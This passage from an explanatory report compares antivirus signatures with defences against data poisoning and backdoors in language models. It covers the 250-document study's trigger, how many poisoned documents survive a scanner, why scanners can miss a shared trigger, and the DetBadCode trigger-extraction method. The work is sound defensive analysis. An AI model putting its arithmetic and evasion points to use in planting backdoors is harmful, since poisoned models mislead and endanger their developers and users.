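The vertical bar means "given that", so P(recorded | reused) is the chance that a pattern is in the database given that the attacker has reused it. The formula leaves out general rules, such as those for insecure code, which do not depend on reuse.

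Here are two examples with invented numbers. One is malware that criminals copy and modify many times, and the other is poison that an attacker designs for a single purpose.

| | Common malware | Custom poison |
|---|---:|---:|
| The attacker reuses an earlier pattern | 90% | 10% |
| Someone recorded it before the scan | 80% | 30% |
| The entry still matches | 80% | 50% |
| Coverage | 57.6% | 1.5% |

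A perfect matching method would raise coverage to 72% of the malware but only 3% of the poison. Even if defenders also recorded every earlier pattern, the database would catch just 10% of the poison, because the other 90% doesn't reuse any earlier pattern.

For malware, a high rate of reuse is realistic. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected about 3.2 million files, half of them malicious, over 64 weeks for *EMBER2024*. The malware came from at least 6,787 families (groups of related programs), but 12 of them supplied 34% of it. The true share may be higher because the researchers discarded near-duplicates from the same week. Only 0.9% of the malicious files from the last 12 weeks (2,709 of 303,000) came from families that were absent from the first 52 weeks and had at least ten files. Including smaller new families would raise that percentage.

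Malware from a known family can still be hard to detect. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) examined VirusTotal's results for 635,000 malware samples. About 21,000 of them belonged to the sload family, yet on average only 39% of the antivirus products flagged a sload sample.

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested nine antivirus products every quarter and found that they detected about 50% of malware downloads in 2024 and over 70% in 2025 (KAIST CSRC, *Is antivirus software actually getting better*, 2026). The products probably use other methods besides signatures, so signatures alone may have caught less.

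Comparable figures for poisoning don't seem to exist, partly because there is no large shared database. Attackers probably reuse poisoned data less often than malware. A criminal can send the same malware to thousands of computers, and it may work on any that lack protection, while someone planting a backdoor can easily switch to a new trigger. Reuse is more likely when attackers share tools, such as the forum plugin for Poison Fountain.

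### Why 250 documents can be enough

A scanner may also catch only part of an attack. The rest can still do harm if it includes as many poisoned samples as the attack needs. For large language models, the best evidence on how many are needed comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

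The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its prompt.

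The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

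In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share of the dataset. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German. It took 50 to 90 poisoned samples for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

The backdoor Anthropic tested, which makes a model write gibberish after a trigger word, does little harm. Anthropic notes that its result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. Some attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, depend on the share of training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples, so a developer can weaken them by adding clean data.

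### How many poisoned documents get through

Suppose that an attack needs 250 documents and that the scanner has recall *r*, with a separate chance of catching each document. If the attacker submits *m* documents, an average of *m*(1 − *r*) survive. For an average of 250 survivors, the attacker must submit:

*m* = 250 / (1 − *r*)

For an average of 250 poisoned documents to survive scanning, an attacker would need to submit 625 at 60% recall and 25,000 at 99%. To be 95% sure of at least 250 survivors, the attacker would need about 680 and 28,000 respectively. If the attacker submitted only 250 documents, a scanner with 60% recall would leave about 100, the number that failed in the study.

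Writing extra documents takes little effort, but getting them into a corpus may be harder. Anthropic argues that this access has always been the main obstacle for attackers. If so, a scanner with 99% recall would seriously hinder them, because they would have to place 100 times as many documents to get the same number past it.

However, the calculation fails if all the documents contain the same trigger. An entry for that trigger catches every document that uses it exactly, and without such an entry the scanner may catch none. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the trigger is in the database. On average, the scanner still catches 60% of the documents, but in any particular attack it catches either all of them or none. The table shows the chance that at least 250 documents survive:

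| Documents submitted | 60% recall, separate chances | 60% chance of an entry for the shared trigger | 99% recall, separate chances | 99% chance of an entry for the shared trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | almost 0% | 40% | almost 0% | 1% |
| 625 | about 50% | 40% | almost 0% | 1% |
| 25,000 | almost 100% | 40% | about 50% | 1% |

When the poisoned documents all share a trigger, submitting more of them does not help the attacker. But if the trigger is missing from the database, an attack succeeds as easily with a few documents as with many.

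All the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments shared a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. One database entry for this string could have removed them all if the scanner searched text that still contained it. A scanner that first deletes everything in angle brackets as HTML would delete the trigger and pass the documents. If the developer's own cleaning kept the bracketed text, the model would still train on the trigger.

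A corpus may also face more than one attack. If a database covers 60% of attacks and five unrelated ones target the same corpus, the chance of stopping all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With 99% coverage, it is 95%.

### Finding 250 documents among 400 million

The same 250 documents are also hard to pick out from the false positives. Suppose a corpus contains 400 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the scanner catches 60% of the poisoned ones, or 150. The table compares two false positive rates. One is 0.1%, Symantec's limit for its signatures. The other is 0.00181%, which Joyce and colleagues cite for TLSH (the similarity digest described earlier) at the threshold they used to find near-duplicates.

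| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision | Review time at one minute per document |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 0.04% | about 6,700 hours |
| 0.00181% | 7,240 | 2.0% | about 120 hours |

Even if the scanner caught all 250 poisoned documents, its precision would rise only to 0.06% in the first case and 3.3% in the second. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned at 60% recall, the scanner could wrongly flag at most one clean document in about 2.7 million.

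The lower rate is also an underestimate for a full scan, because it applies to a single comparison between two files. A scanner that compared every document with 1,000 stored digests could have a false positive rate of up to 1.8%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 7.2 million clean documents.

A developer might delete 400,000 flagged documents out of 400 million, but that would not reveal whether an attack had taken place. Counting the matches for each entry separately helps. An entry for "quillamp" normally matches almost nothing, so 150 matches would stand out even if broader entries had flagged hundreds of thousands of other documents.

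### How long a signature takes to arrive

Antivirus companies have to work quickly. Kaspersky's products found an average of 522,000 new malicious files a day in 2026 (CNews, *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов*, 2026), up from 500,000 in 2025 (Kaspersky, *The number of the year*, 2025). Many of these files are probably variants of known families, so the number of new attacks is likely much smaller.

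Measured detection delays vary widely. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) cites a study in which 66% of malware was detectable within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month.

Haq and colleagues checked 1,500 recent samples on VirusTotal every day for 90 days. On the first day, an average of about 64% of the antivirus products flagged each sample. The figure rose to almost 69% over the first 30 days and then barely changed. But the samples were four to eleven days old when the test began, so the researchers missed the period in which detection may improve fastest.

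Some malware gets past every product at first. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal had initially detected. When VirusTotal rescanned the files at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one.

Vereczki, in *Traditional Antivirus Can Only Detect Malware That Matches Known Patterns*, gives much worse figures from an analysis by the security company OPSWAT. The median delay in detection was two days, and antivirus products detected only 3.7% of the files within 24 hours. OPSWAT's own system had identified all of these files before antivirus products did, so the 3.7% is not comparable with the 66% for malware in general. OPSWAT also sells that system as a remedy for the delay. On the other hand, its calculation of the delay left out files that antivirus products took very long to detect or never detected.

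A delay of two days may still leave most victims protected. If criminals use a piece of malware evenly over *T* days and the signature arrives after *d* days, it is available for this fraction of the time:

1 − *d*/*T*

A signature that arrives two days into a 30-day campaign can cover the remaining 93% of it. But a model usually trains on a corpus once, so a signature that arrives the day after training ends is too late for that model.

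A poisoned page may sit in a web archive for months before anyone trains on it, and the attacker can't easily change the archived copy. Anthropic argues that this somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison. A developer should therefore scan the corpus again just before training, with the latest version of the database.

Someone must still discover the poison during those months. The first evidence may be the behaviour of a model already trained on the poisoned pages, unless the attackers announce their campaign, as Poison Fountain did, or an analyst finds the pages some other way.

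### Retiring old signatures

Antivirus databases also lose entries. In December 2025, ClamAV retired old signatures, which reduced its main database file from 163 to 85 megabytes and its daily file from 62 to 22, a combined reduction of about 52%. ClamAV (2025) explained that the database had grown without limit since 2002 and become expensive to distribute. The team chose which signatures to keep based on how often they had matched files in its own and its partners' data over an extended period. It expected the engine to use noticeably less memory, possibly up to 25% less.

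Attackers could return to old malware. Even if ClamAV then restores the retired signatures as promised, the first victims might have no protection.

Antivirus products can also lose detections within weeks. In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) submitted new malware to VirusTotal every day for 30 days. Every product later missed some samples it had flagged. The researchers looked only at the verdicts, so retired signatures are just one possible cause.

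A poisoning database would need a different policy, because old poison can return without any action by the attacker. If a developer adds a web crawl from 2021 to a new corpus, any poison in that crawl comes with it. An entry that has matched nothing in recent crawls could still be the only one that matches the old poison. Storing a million 50-byte trigger strings would also take only 50 megabytes, although the search tree built from them would need more. The maintainers could move inactive entries to a separate archive database, which developers would use whenever they added old data.

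### When the signature comes after training

A new signature can protect later models, but the developer must repair or retrain a model that has already trained on the poison. Antivirus programs have a similar limit. They can quarantine a malicious file by moving it to a place where it cannot run. This is enough if the file has never run, but a file that has run may already have stolen passwords or installed other programs, and quarantine will not undo that.

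Retraining from scratch on a cleaned corpus is the most reliable solution and the most expensive. A developer who saved copies of the model during training might be able to resume from one of them instead. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the corpus, the model would have seen 100 of them after 40% of training, which was too few for a backdoor in the 250-document study. The developer could resume from that point on clean data, but would still have to repeat the other 60% of training and then test for the backdoor.

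Further training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor. In the 250-document study, researchers trained Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. More training on ordinary text slowly made the backdoor less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, and they could not explain the pattern.

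Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The researchers trained the models on German questions with English answers, to teach them not to reply in German. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it to almost zero.

These results may be too optimistic for real attacks. The researchers knew which behaviour to correct, whereas a developer who has found only a suspicious string may not know what it does. The researchers also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor from their main experiment would survive realistic safety training. They note that Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors that persisted through such training, particularly in larger models.

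A signature can still help with the repair. A developer who knows the trigger can put it in test prompts before and after the extra training to check whether the training removed the backdoor.

### Extracting triggers from suspect data

A developer could avoid some late discoveries by searching the corpus for triggers before training. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes DetBadCode, a program that does this for code. It extends KillBadCode, one of the detectors that Xiao and colleagues tried on FunPoison.

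DetBadCode relies on ordinary code being repetitive. It trains a simple language model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code to predict each token from the three before it, much as Symantec's Hancock predicted each byte from the previous four. An attacker's trigger usually makes the code harder to predict.

To find such triggers, the program deletes one token at a time from each piece of suspect code and measures how much easier the rest becomes to predict. For example, `get_soup_quillamp` becomes more ordinary without "quillamp". Many harmless tokens are also surprising in a single program, so DetBadCode adds up the improvements for each token across the whole dataset:

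score(*t*) = Σ [*H*(*s*) − *H*(*s* without *t*)]

Here *H*(*s*) measures how badly the model predicts the code *s*, and the sum includes only cases where deleting the token *t* makes prediction easier. The ten tokens with the highest scores become candidates.

Two more checks reduce false positives. The first keeps only candidates that occur unusually often with one label, because a backdoor connects its trigger to the output that the attacker wants. The second tests whether a candidate token can be removed from a program without breaking the code or changing its meaning. DetBadCode deletes the program from the training data if any candidate can be removed this way, and otherwise keeps it.

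Yuan and colleagues tested five kinds of poisoning on datasets for four tasks, with 1% of the training samples poisoned. KillBadCode, which lacks the two further checks, caught all the poisoned samples in all 20 combinations. Its false positive rates ranged from 0.5% to 23.4%, with an average of 6.8%. The researchers then tried the full DetBadCode on three of the five kinds of poisoning, mostly those with high false positive rates. It again caught everything:

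| Task | False positive rate, KillBadCode | False positive rate, DetBadCode | Time, KillBadCode | Time, DetBadCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding defects | 14.5% | 6.3% | 20 min | 25 min |
| Recognising copied code | 13.3% | 6.4% | 21 min | 27 min |
| Code search | 8.8% | 6.5% | 43 min | 55 min |
| Code repair | 2.6% | 2.0% | 5 min | 8 min |

Cleaning the data also stopped the attacks from working. Without a defence, the triggers in the defect-finding task produced the attacker's label 99% of the time. After cleaning, they did so 34% of the time, close to the 31% that a model trained without poisoned data produced through ordinary mistakes.

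More capable language models were worse detectors. In one test, the simple model had a false positive rate of 3.8%, compared with 65% for CodeBERT and 93% for Code Llama, which also took many hours longer. According to the researchers, larger models use much more of the surrounding code to make predictions, so an inserted trigger disturbs them less.

The paper's precision figures, between 78% and 100%, are misleadingly high because they apply to a dataset with about as many poisoned samples as clean ones. If 1% of samples were poisoned, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 6.8% would have a precision of only about 13%. At that false positive rate, a scan of 400 million documents would remove about 27 million clean ones.

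Poison in a large corpus would also be much rarer than in these tests. The defect-finding dataset had about 219 poisoned programs, close to the 250 documents in the language-model study, but only about 21,600 clean ones. Among 400 million documents, far more harmless names and misspellings could score high enough to push the trigger out of the top ten.

The method also depends on its clean examples being free of poison. When the researchers poisoned 0.5% of them, recall fell from 100% to 0.1%, because the model had learned to predict the trigger. A developer would therefore need a small collection of trustworthy code from another source. This code does not have to closely resemble the suspect data, since clean examples from a different Java collection still gave 100% recall in one test.

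Triggers designed to look natural were somewhat harder to find, with average recall of 96% for one such attack and 95% for another. In a separate test with triggers written by a language model, recall was 94%, but the false positive rate rose to 24%. A very common word such as "get", which appears in 61% of the Python samples, would be harder still to identify, but the backdoor hardly worked when the researchers used it as the trigger. They also warn that DetBadCode may miss backdoors that respond to a style of programming, because these have no trigger word to extract.

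An extracted token needs more work before it is a good signature. One of the triggers in the tests was "rb", which programmers also write when they open a file to read raw bytes, so a database entry for those two letters would flag a lot of ordinary code. An analyst could limit the entry to names that end in `_rb` and test it on clean programs before sharing it. Yuan and colleagues removed poison only from the datasets in which they had found the triggers, so they did not test whether the tokens would be useful on other datasets. A developer could look for new triggers by running the extraction on each new dataset before training.
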